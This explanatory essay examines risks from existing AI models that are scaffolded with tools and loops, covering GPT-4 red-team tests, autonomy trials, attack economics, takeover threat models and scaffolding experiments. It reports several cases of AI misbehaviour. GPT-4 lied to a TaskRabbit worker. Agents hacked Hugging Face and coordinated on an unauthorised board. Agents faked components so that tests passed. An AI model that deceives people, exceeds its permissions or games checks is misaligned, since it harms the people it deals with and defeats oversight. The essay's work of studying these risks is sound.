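# Risks from existing AI models: what narrow systems can already do when scaled and scaffolded

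## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Risks from existing AI models are the harms that AI systems already in use can cause without having reached human-level general intelligence. The debate is mostly about large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text and that developers then train further to follow instructions. The usual reference point is GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023. The claim is that models like GPT-4 or its successors could cause serious harm if they were made larger, run for longer and connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Older writing on the dangers of AI dealt largely with hypothetical machines that would outthink people at everything.

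### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that current models can already contribute to a catastrophe, such as a deliberately started epidemic or a cyberattack that cripples essential services. The weak claim is that they already cause serious but limited harm, such as fraud, abusive images, and bad advice that somebody follows. A person can accept the weak claim and reject the strong one.

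The two claims often appear together. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in an online publication about AI, comes close to making the strong claim in one sentence: "Narrow expertise in a dangerous domain is enough to cause disaster." The present-day harms it lists are smaller. AI has upended the job market for translators, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered its users to excess, may have played a part in several suicides. The article grants that none of this is yet on a catastrophic scale, but argues that the damage from today's models could grow. Much of the disagreement over the strong claim is about whether anyone is justified in saying "can" instead of "could".

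The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews evidence up to December 2025 and had advisers from more than 30 countries, finds stronger evidence for one of the two claims than for the other. It treats the use of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent as well documented, although systematic figures on how common or severe these harms are remain scarce. On biological weapons, it reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices. Those tests did not show that the models would help them. The report also judges that current systems lack the abilities needed to escape human control altogether.

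### Narrow, general and superintelligent AI

Whether GPT-4 counts as "narrow" depends on which of two definitions one uses. Under the stricter one, which Bengio and colleagues adopt, narrow AI performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. GPT-4 writes code, translates, summarises and answers exam questions, so under this definition it is "general-purpose" rather than narrow.

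The looser usage classifies AI by how it compares with people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) is any AI without human-level ability across that whole range, however strong it is in some areas, so the term includes GPT-4 and today's models. Transformer's article uses "narrow" in roughly this way. A superintelligence would far exceed the best human minds at nearly everything, and neither form of the claim assumes one.

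There is no agreed test for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes one based on a standard psychological theory of human mental abilities. It covers ten areas worth ten points each, and a full score represents the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. The spread across areas matters more than the totals, because it shows why "narrow" only partly describes these models. GPT-4 scored eight out of ten for general knowledge and six for reading and writing, but zero for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, for vision and for hearing. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

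Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the scoring's equal weights, because a system that retains nothing between sessions could in principle still score 90 points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the same definition as requiring parity in every area, so the systems of 2025 fail whatever their total score. It also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether a system must act on its own or need only perform when prompted.

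The total may be the wrong measure of danger, though. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a 2023 British government paper, attributed the risk to what a model can do and how people use it, rather than to the range of tasks at which it matches humans.

### The model and what surrounds it

That British paper also defined a *frontier model* as one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models qualify changes over time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023, and by October 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn it from both ChatGPT and its programming interface. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing used to train it. It also describes the frontier as shifting with a model's tools and permissions, so the same model can be more or less dangerous depending on the software around it.

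Such software is called a *scaffold*. It gives a model tools, memory, checks, or a loop of action and feedback. Many engineers say "harness" instead, and *Harness Engineering* (2026) uses both words. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple example. A program sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a command for the computer to run. The program runs the command, adds the command and its result to the model's input, and sends everything back for another round. A scaffold can change a model's performance without changing anything inside the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds raised a small model's scores in all 72 runs.

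An *agent* is a model in a scaffold that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help. A coding agent, for example, might open the files of a faulty program, change a line, run the tests and try again if they fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the steps have uncertain outcomes, which separates an agent from an ordinary script.

An agent's *token budget* is the amount of text it may read and write on one task, which limits how long it can keep working. Models handle text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word, so a budget of a million tokens allows roughly 750,000 words. The budget measures the computing used to run a model, as opposed to training it.

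*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they have. If students with a chatbot finish a laboratory exercise in four hours and students with a search engine need six, the uplift is two hours. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. A model that writes convincing scam emails adds little risk if scammers can already buy equally good ones for the same price.

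A model can provide uplift without adding marginal risk. It might save a would-be attacker a week of reading but leave the chance of an attack unchanged, because reading was not the hard part. The strong claim also depends on this distinction, since it is informative about AI only if the model makes a catastrophe more likely or worse than it would otherwise have been. Libraries and search engines also "contribute" to catastrophes in the sense that a culprit may have used them.

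### The first tests, 2022 and 2023

The claim took its current form around the release of GPT-4. Posts on LessWrong, a forum that had long focused on hypothetical superintelligence, began to shift towards the misuse of existing systems after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and shifted slightly further after GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a "system card", a document that describes a model's safety problems and what the developer did about them. From August 2022, months before GPT-4's release, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields including chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity. They tested early versions of the model, some of which had few safeguards.

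In the weapons tests, the testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. This was an early, informal measurement of uplift, using questions the testers chose themselves. But GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, or contained errors that could have derailed a project, and the testers failed to make it engineer new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to build such a weapon, since the builder would still need restricted materials and equipment.

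In cybersecurity, GPT-4 could explain some flaws in a piece of code if the code was short enough for it to read at once. It did poorly at building attacks that exploited those flaws, and it was no improvement on existing tools for breaking into or moving through networks. It was good at drafting deceptive emails when given background on the target.

One tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a web search and several chemistry tools. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the combination found alternative compounds that were for sale. The system card warned that the same approach could work for dangerous substances. This example illustrates the claim about scaffolds, because the tester added tools without changing the model.

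In the most ambitious test, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC investigated whether this program, given a little money and an account on a cloud service, could make more money, set up more copies and make itself harder to shut down. GPT-4 was ineffective at this, but ARC had not trained it for the task and did not have the final version OpenAI released.

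The best-known story about GPT-4 comes from these trials. The model got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the kind of visual puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. When the worker asked if they were dealing with a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Early press coverage wrongly suggested that the model had thought of hiring a human. GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, but according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers suggested hiring a worker, provided the TaskRabbit account, and did the clicking and typing because the model could not browse the web.

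Later in 2023 the same testing group, by then called METR, published the fuller study by Kinniment and colleagues. They built four agents, three on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave them 12 tasks, from finding a password in a computer's files to stealing a student's university login by email. (The student had agreed, and the researchers intercepted the messages.) The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the email task, one agent took more than a hundred actions, but it researched someone else with the student's name and wrote its phishing email for that person. When the models refused to continue, the researchers edited out the refusals because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports similar tests, in which the model had no successes in 100 trials of self-replication tasks, although it completed some of the intermediate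 steps.

On 30 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4 came out, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that split a user's goal into smaller tasks and had an OpenAI model work through them using web searches and saved files. It spread quickly but disappointed many who tried it. Auto-GPT lost track of what it had already done and repeated itself, and every step added to the user's bill. According to the British government paper, it often got stuck in a loop.

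Within days of Auto-GPT's release, a user turned it into ChaosGPT, with instructions to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The program searched for the most destructive weapons, settled on a Soviet hydrogen bomb from 1961, and tried to enlist a second AI agent, which declined. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023), its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* agreed that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to do harm. But it argued that ChaosGPT showed how quickly someone will ask an AI system to do severe damage, and that one such user is enough if a system capable of it is ever built.

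Agents' failures in 2023 are a poor guide to what they can do now. They often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, drawing on METR's data, estimated that in April 2026 the best agents succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 17 hours, though METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours.

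### Three levels of "already possible"

The claim that a harm is "already possible" may mean one of three things. *Shown in a test* means that a model has done the task while researchers watched. *Used by someone* means that someone has used a model for that purpose outside a test, whether or not it worked. *Harm measured* means that somebody has established actual damage, in money, injuries or lives, and has good grounds for tracing it to the model. GPT-4's search for purchasable chemicals was shown in a test. ChaosGPT was used by someone, with almost no measured harm. Harm can also occur without an attacker, as it may have among the users whom GPT-4o flattered.

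The weak claim is that damage is happening, so it has to meet the standard of measured harm. The strong claim cannot meet that standard until a catastrophe has occurred, so its defenders must extrapolate from tests and smaller incidents. The strong claim may still be true, but judging it depends a good deal on what each kind of evidence can show.

Arguments can show that a danger does not require general intelligence, but they cannot show that a particular model poses it. A successful test proves that a model can do a task with a certain scaffold and budget, but it may overstate what the model would achieve in messier conditions, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". A failed test does not rule out the danger. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results set no upper limit on the risk from GPT-4, because other people could train it further, write a better scaffold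 or build tools to suit it. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability may not show up in testing. Trials that compare people with and without a model measure uplift directly, but they use stand-in tasks because running the real ones would be unethical.

Reports of misuse from AI companies and security firms show that someone tried to misuse a model. They seldom show whether the attempt would have failed without the model, and they miss much of what people do with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer monitoring them. An investigation of a single case can provide the best evidence about cause, but it provides little evidence about how often such cases happen. Counts of incidents and losses help measure frequency, but they rise when people report more as well as when more goes wrong. Forecasts cover what has not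 happened yet, and are about as reliable as the forecasters' past predictions on similar questions.

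## Arguments that a system need not be general to be dangerous

People who think that AI could do serious harm without matching humans at everything give three main reasons. Skill in a single dangerous field may be enough. Cheap automation may make previously unprofitable attacks profitable. And moderate harms may worsen one another until they amount to a catastrophe. The argument from cost mostly supports the weak claim, while the other two are meant to support the strong one.

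### One dangerous skill

Transformer makes the argument from a single skill. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. In some fields, such as biology and hacking, a person with enough skill could do enormous damage.
2. An AI system can be highly skilled in one of these fields and poor at most other things.
3. Someone who wants to do the damage can get such a system and use it.
4. So an AI system can contribute to a catastrophe without general intelligence.

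The article compares a system that is superhuman in one harmful area and mediocre elsewhere to a gun in a toddler's hands. It predicts that such systems will pose the first society-wide dangers, because AI has progressed so unevenly.

The second premise is the easiest to accept. Chess programs beat every human player and can do nothing else. Some specialised biological software is both narrow in this strict sense and potentially harmful. Fattahi (2026), summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, puts the share of high-performing biological AI tools with misuse potential at 23%. Manipulation is another plausible example. A developer can collect feedback from millions of people, the task requires little knowledge of the wider world, and the data stays useful because human psychology changes slowly. A system might therefore become very good at manipulating people's emotions without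 being able to out-argue them.

The argument is weaker on how a system's skill would lead to damage. A biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment, someone who wants to carry it out, and tacit know-how, the practical knowledge people gain from laboratory work. Transformer's own example is a malicious expert, who already has the training and the intent, but there are few such people. For the much larger number of people without training, a model may remove one obstacle and leave the others in place.

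The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini offers a partial reply in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025). He points out that most large-scale harms require several kinds of expertise, so an attacker has to recruit others, any of whom might go to the police. A knowledgeable model could replace those accomplices. Carlini presents this as a danger from models much better than those of early 2025. His argument also fits poorly with the single-skill argument, because a model that knows one field can replace only one accomplice. On this reasoning, the breadth of general-purpose models makes them more dangerous than a specialised tool, even if they fall well short of AGI.

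### What the model adds

The single-skill argument also leaves out marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) presents a six-step method for assessing marginal risk, designed for open-weight models. An analyst identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model. The analyst then provides evidence that the model increases the risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the increase, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

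Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk to society, though this did not mean they were wrong.

They then applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long used "fuzzers", programs that bombard software with unexpected input until something breaks, and defenders could use language models for the same searches. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images altered without the subject's consent to be considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but users could now adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and someone with no expertise could then produce pictures on a laptop or phone. Cases had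 already occurred. In early 2024, the evidence of added risk was stronger for these images than for hacking, even though hacking sounds more dangerous.

The low rating for flaw-finding assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would pay to use them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. These assumptions need rechecking as models improve. *AI security policy*, an essay on the technology blog Educated Guesswork, describes existing models as able to mount sophisticated cyberattacks.

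The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It also argues that a comparison made at release cannot determine how much harm a model will do later. Users may bypass its safeguards or train them away, and stronger reasoning makes a model without working safeguards more useful for misuse. It therefore recommends deciding in advance which conditions would trigger a new comparison.

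The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose each of ten successive models raises some risk by 5% over the model before it. Each increase looks minor, but together they raise the risk by about 63%. A developer who compares a new model only with its competitors will miss this, so they should also compare it with a world that has no such models.

### Attacks that become worth trying

Carlini's main argument is about phishing and does not depend on a model having exceptional skill. In phishing, a criminal sends a message that tricks somebody into sending money, revealing a password or installing harmful software. Mass phishing emails are cheap but mostly fail. "Spear phishing", which tailors the deception to one victim, works better, but researching the target may take a person hours or days, so it pays only against valuable victims. Most people are also unwilling to cheat an elderly stranger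 out of their savings. A language model can do the research in minutes or hours at a tiny fraction of the cost, and Carlini expects no such reluctance from it.

The argument has two premises. Profit-seeking criminals make an attempt only when they expect it to pay, and language models greatly reduce the cost of an attempt without reducing its chance of success by as much. It follows that criminals will attack people who were previously not worth the trouble. An attempt pays when

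success rate × gain from a success > cost of the attempt.

In an invented case, one in a thousand of a criminal's attempts succeeds. If a person makes each attempt at a cost of $4, a success costs $4,000 on average and has to bring in more than that to be profitable. If automation cuts the cost of an attempt to $0.04, the gain needed falls to $40, and far more people can lose $40 than $4,000. Even if automated attempts succeeded only a tenth as often as human ones, the gain needed would be $400, a tenth of the original figure.

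The hundredfold cut in this example matches Carlini's estimate of how far model prices fell in the three years to March 2025. But besides paying for the model, a fraudster still has to collect the money and avoid arrest, and cheaper models may not help much with either.

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) states the same condition in terms of defence. In its model, every attack that the defender fails to block succeeds, so attacking becomes unprofitable once the share blocked exceeds 1 − (cost ÷ gain). With the invented figures of a $4 cost and a $4,000 gain, defenders have to block more than 99.9% of attempts. If the cost falls to $0.04, they have to block more than 99.999%, which means letting through fewer than one attempt in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000.

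*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the one-time cost, paid before reaching any victim, of finding a flaw and building a way to exploit it. Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals concentrate on popular software.

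Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on a small program with 10,000 users earns $1 per user and costs $50,000 to develop, so it loses $40,000. If AI cuts the development cost to $500, the same attack makes $9,500. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that this change has begun, because agents can already inspect small or poorly maintained programs and find common kinds of flaw. The flaws are often simple, but they are numerous, and some are in neglected components of essential infrastructure.

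Carlini and colleagues also explain why unreliable models are good enough for crime. A hospital cannot accept a system that invents facts in 10% of cases, but a criminal whose attempts fail 10% of the time for that reason loses only about 10% of the proceeds. This holds as long as failures have few other consequences, but one clumsy attempt may alert the victim or the police.

The expected increase in the number of attacks is much less certain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates total attempts with and without AI by multiplying the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes. The modeled total generally rises with AI, partly because new people become attackers, but it falls for the most capable espionage groups.

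The cost argument explains little about attackers who are not after money. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes criminals, who spread their efforts over poorly defended targets, from states preparing to disrupt an enemy and from people who only want to cause chaos. Such states are almost indifferent to cost, and both they and the people seeking chaos may attack heavily defended systems that many institutions share. The paper concludes that a long record of small, criminal attacks is very weak evidence of how likely a large one is. The cost argument can therefore explain a surge in fraud, but it gives little support to the strong claim.

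### Defenders can use AI too

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative advantage of attackers or defenders, often judged by how much each has to spend to prevail. If AI makes both more effective, either side could gain the advantage. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) draws on a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Attackers benefit at first because they can use any flaw the defender has missed, but a fixed piece of software has a finite number of flaws, so with enough investment the defender could find them all.

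In a hypothetical program with 100 flaws, an attacker who finds one at random has a 95% chance of being able to use it if the defender has fixed five, and a 1% chance if the defender has fixed 99. Real software keeps changing, however, and repairs can introduce new flaws.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case for relying on defence. They argue that developers cannot build a useful model that is impossible to misuse, because the harm depends on context that the model lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or phishing. The main defences should therefore be where the attack arrives. For phishing, these are spam filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training, and for biological weapons, checks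 on the purchase of materials. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own systems before an attacker does. Training models to be useless at finding flaws would deprive defenders of that help, while determined attackers could train their own models.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect deployment to limit harm. Organisations have to build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators before a new ability has much effect, and they tend to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. This is a reasonable answer to fears of accidents or sudden mass unemployment, but not to the cost argument. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, acknowledges that an attacker need not wait for any organisation to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends entirely on the offence-defence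 balance and on investment in resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

The follow-up cites fuzzers as a precedent. Fuzzers have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools. The transition to a safer internet was still rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

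There is little direct evidence on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on live contests in which AI agents attacked opponents' computers and defended their own. When a successful defence also had to keep the service running, the difference between attack and defence was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that attackers always have the advantage, but it does not prove that the two sides are equal. The contests also placed attackers and defenders under the same constraints, whereas a small hospital and the criminal group attacking it are not. In biosecurity, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

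Organisations that barely defend themselves are the hardest cases for the optimistic view. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations" and cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Many such firms assumed that nobody would bother to attack them, and they were often right while skilled criminals were scarce. Cheap automated attacks undermine that assumption, and better defensive tools don't help a firm that doesn't install them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that defensive AI is still unreliable and hard to introduce safely into working systems. It applies the same reasoning to countries that lack access to the best models because of price, infrastructure or another government's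 export controls.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and they don't expect the transition to go smoothly without public investment. They still prefer that investment to restrictions on models, partly because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months.

Critics object to comparing AI with earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees about the slow effects on jobs, but thinks AI differs in having dangerous abilities that its own developers fail to anticipate, and that this may justify keeping some products off the market. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past inventions. It still suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right,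 because avoiding slowing down defenders is even more important if the technology is abnormal.

### Harms that make each other worse

Carlini also worries about small mistakes by widely used systems, which might add up to a billion dollars of damage spread over a few hundred million people. That is simple addition. The compounding argument says that the total can be greater than the sum of its parts. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, a philosophy paper from Oxford, states it as three premises:

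1. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than they would separately.
3. The combined damage will be enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe.

Bales uses "catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship. This is far worse than a deadly epidemic or a crippled power grid.

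Bales supports the second premise mainly by describing how one harm can weaken a society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality may cause unrest. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions; at its peak, Covid left British health services with little spare capacity. Wealthy people who can buy protection may see less reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is. A cyberattack that a well-run state would recover from might do lasting damage to a state already struggling with all these problems.

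The paper then suggests three routes to catastrophe. A small group might gain lasting and extreme power. People might hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody could correct the results. Or AI systems might deliberately seize control, which would be easier in a society that had already given them power and lost its ability to respond.

The first premise is well supported and the second is plausible, but interactions can also reduce harm. Bales notes that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation that also reduces other harms from AI, and that AI might make governments more capable. Bales sets these possibilities aside because the paper is about how things could go badly wrong. The paper can therefore show that a route to catastrophe exists, but not how likely it is.

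Some of the component harms may also be easier to contain than the argument assumes. People learn to avoid addictive products, and engineers can foresee the danger of running a power grid through a single AI system. Greater inequality need not become permanent as long as poorer citizens can vote to redistribute wealth. Propaganda is more worrying because it weakens the collective decisions that these remedies depend on.

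Bales doesn't apply the argument to existing models. Bales assumes that AI will rapidly become more capable and more widespread, but also that no single actor dominates at the outset and that change stays slow enough for people to follow. The argument shows that a catastrophe need not begin with a superintelligence, but not that today's systems would be enough to cause one.

### Takeover by language models, as judged in 2024

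Transformer's article makes an exception for loss of control, which it treats as a danger that does depend on AGI. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute avoided the question of generality in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024). He listed seven characteristics that AI might need to take over the world with catastrophic results, and compared them with the language models of the time.

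Six of the seven items on Baum's list are abilities, adapted from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: increasing one's own intelligence, planning against intelligent opposition, manipulating people, hacking, developing new technology and doing economically productive work. The seventh is having goals that would lead to catastrophe if the system achieved them. The risk is then the probability that a system could take over, multiplied by the probability that catastrophe would follow if it could. Baum warned that the list might be neither necessary nor sufficient.

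Models showed some sign of all six abilities, but Baum found large gaps in four. The most important gap was in planning. When researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still made sense with the words in reverse order, it offered "We need both to survive", which becomes the nonsensical "Survive to both need we". Models could generate training data to improve themselves at mathematics or coding, but only within those areas. People used them as tools for hacking and scientific research, but no one had shown that they could run an operation on their own. Models looked more capable of manipulation and economically productive work, though false statements and loss-making businesses raised doubts about both.

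Baum concluded that the probability of existing models being capable of takeover was low, perhaps very low, but not zero. Baum reasoned that models might have undiscovered abilities, theorists might be wrong about what takeover requires, and a model might conceal what it could do.

Two of those four gaps, autonomous hacking and planning, have since narrowed a great deal. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days and coordinated the hack on an unauthorised message board. This was done autonomously and took sustained planning. Agents also now complete software tasks of a day or more, which require far more planning than writing a reversible sentence.

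Progress on the other two gaps is harder to judge by Baum's standards. Fattahi reports gold-medal performance in mathematics and doctoral-level results on science tests. These abilities are relevant to research, but they are not the same as independently developing a technology to overpower people. Baum's threshold for much greater concern about self-improvement was that existing models do most of the cutting-edge work on new ones, which requires more than assisting human researchers.

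In 2024, Baum saw no need for drastic measures against takeover, but recommended monitoring these characteristics and being ready to halt further development if they changed significantly.

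## Experiments on scaffolding: what tools, loops and retrieval add to a fixed model

Baum mostly judged the language models of 2024 as they stood, but the strong claim also covers models that people connect to tools and leave running. Researchers can measure what this setup adds by keeping a model fixed and changing its scaffold. They have mostly used harmless tasks, such as repairing programs and using the web to answer questions, because a computer can mark the results. An attacker would need many of the same skills, such as completing a long series of steps and recovering from errors.

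### The parts of a scaffold

A language model without scaffolding receives one piece of text and produces another. Suppose the owner of a calendar program that shows some events on the wrong day gives the model a description of the problem and a page of code. The model can suggest a correction, but it cannot open the program's other files or run the corrected version.

A bare model has to get the whole repair right in one attempt, while a model in a loop can base each action on the result of the previous one. For example, it can run the program with a meeting at midnight in Tokyo and see that the program returns the wrong date.

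Tools determine which actions a model can take. Without a command line, it can only guess what a command would print. But more tools do not always help. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, with mini-SWE-agent, a free harness that gives the model only a command line. Claude Code has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and the instructions and tool descriptions it sends with every step are about 20 times as long. Averaged over four models, the two harnesses' success rates on several hundred programming tasks differed by 0.2 percentage points.

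Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and putting the relevant passages into the model's input. It helps when the model's knowledge is missing or out of date, or when the material is too long to read at once. The calendar program, for example, may have thousands of files, and the rules for a country's time zone may have changed since the model's training. But retrieval helps only if the search finds the right passage. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules. One handled 93.6% of cases correctly with a scaffold that included a reviewer, but 82.1% when it could reach the rules only by searching for them.

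Memory helps a model work within its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. After a hundred commands, the record of the work may no longer fit. A scaffold can summarise the older parts or save notes to a file, so that the model doesn't repeat itself as Auto-GPT did in 2023. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), which varied one component at a time across 176 settings, found that memory management helped mostly by keeping the record from outgrowing the window, and that it mattered more with smaller windows.

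A bare model gets one attempt at an answer, but a scaffold can let it check its work and try again. For example, the scaffold can run the calendar program's tests after every change and return any failures to the model. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that agents which ran tests after their last edit had about twice the odds of solving a programming task. The comparison adjusted for the scaffold, programming language and run length, but the result is still a correlation, and some tasks may be easier both to test and to solve.

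A scaffold can also produce several complete repairs and choose among them. This helps because a model's answers vary from run to run, so one run may fail where another succeeds. If the program has good tests, the scaffold can keep a version that passes. Otherwise it can take the most common answer or ask a second model to rate the candidates, though the quality of the result is then limited by the quality of the rating.

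Finally, several agents can divide the work. One plans the repair, another edits the code and a third reviews it. Each has less to keep track of, and the reviewer starts without seeing the editor's reasoning. But if all three are copies of one model, they may share a misunderstanding. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* found that a planning stage made weaker models more accurate, but mainly reduced the cost of running stronger ones.

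### How retries change a long task

Small improvements at each step can greatly change the outcome of a long task. Suppose the calendar repair takes 32 steps, the agent gets each step right 80% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job. The chance of success is 0.8^32, or about 0.08%.

If the agent can try each step up to three times, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Each step then succeeds 99.2% of the time, and the whole 32-step task succeeds about 77% of the time (0.992³²). The model itself is unchanged, and the agent needs an average of only 1.24 tries per step.

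This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, that the agent notices every failure, and that a failed try does no lasting harm. The result is sensitive to all three assumptions:

| Conditions for the 32-step task | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| One try per step | 0.08% |
| Up to two tries per step | 27% |
| Up to three tries per step | 77% |
| Up to three tries, but the agent misses one failure in ten | 38% |
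| Up to three tries, but one failure in ten ruins the whole task | 38% |
| Up to three tries, but each retry works only half the time | 19% |

In practice, an agent's repeated attempts at a task are not independent. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, and it passed at least once in three attempts 75.1% of the time. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been about 95%. It was lower because the model tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Retrying can correct a slip, but it helps little when the model misunderstands the task or cannot do it.

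Agents also miss their own failures. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts by various models chose the right place, but 518 failed solely because the answer left out documents that the user had asked the agent to name. An agent gets no error message when it does not follow part of its instructions. Dan and colleagues describe agents that could not download a software component and sometimes built a fake one. Their repairs passed the tests on the agent's own computer but failed on a clean one.

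A failed attempt can do lasting harm. A programmer can usually restore yesterday's version of the calendar program, but in 13 of Dan and colleagues' trials an agent rebuilt a component with the wrong version of a supporting program, and the final test then crashed. Outside a test, a sent email can't be taken back, and a failed break-in may alert the defender. The calculation overstates the benefit of retries most in tasks like these.

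The starting figure of 0.08%, on the other hand, is too low for much ordinary work. An agent that edits the wrong file at step 5 may notice the mistake at step 12 and go back. Many tasks can also be done well in more than one way.

### Estimates from 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first broad attempt to compare such additions, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed ways to improve a model after its main training run and sorted them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and better data for further training. Prompting here means changing the model's input, for example by adding solved examples or asking it to reason step by step.

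These methods improve different things, so Davidson and colleagues converted the improvements into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C scores 40% on a test, and a tool raises its score to 50%. They then estimate C′, the amount of computing needed to train a model that scores 50% without the tool. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C. A gain of 5 means the tool helped as much on that test as training with five times the computing.

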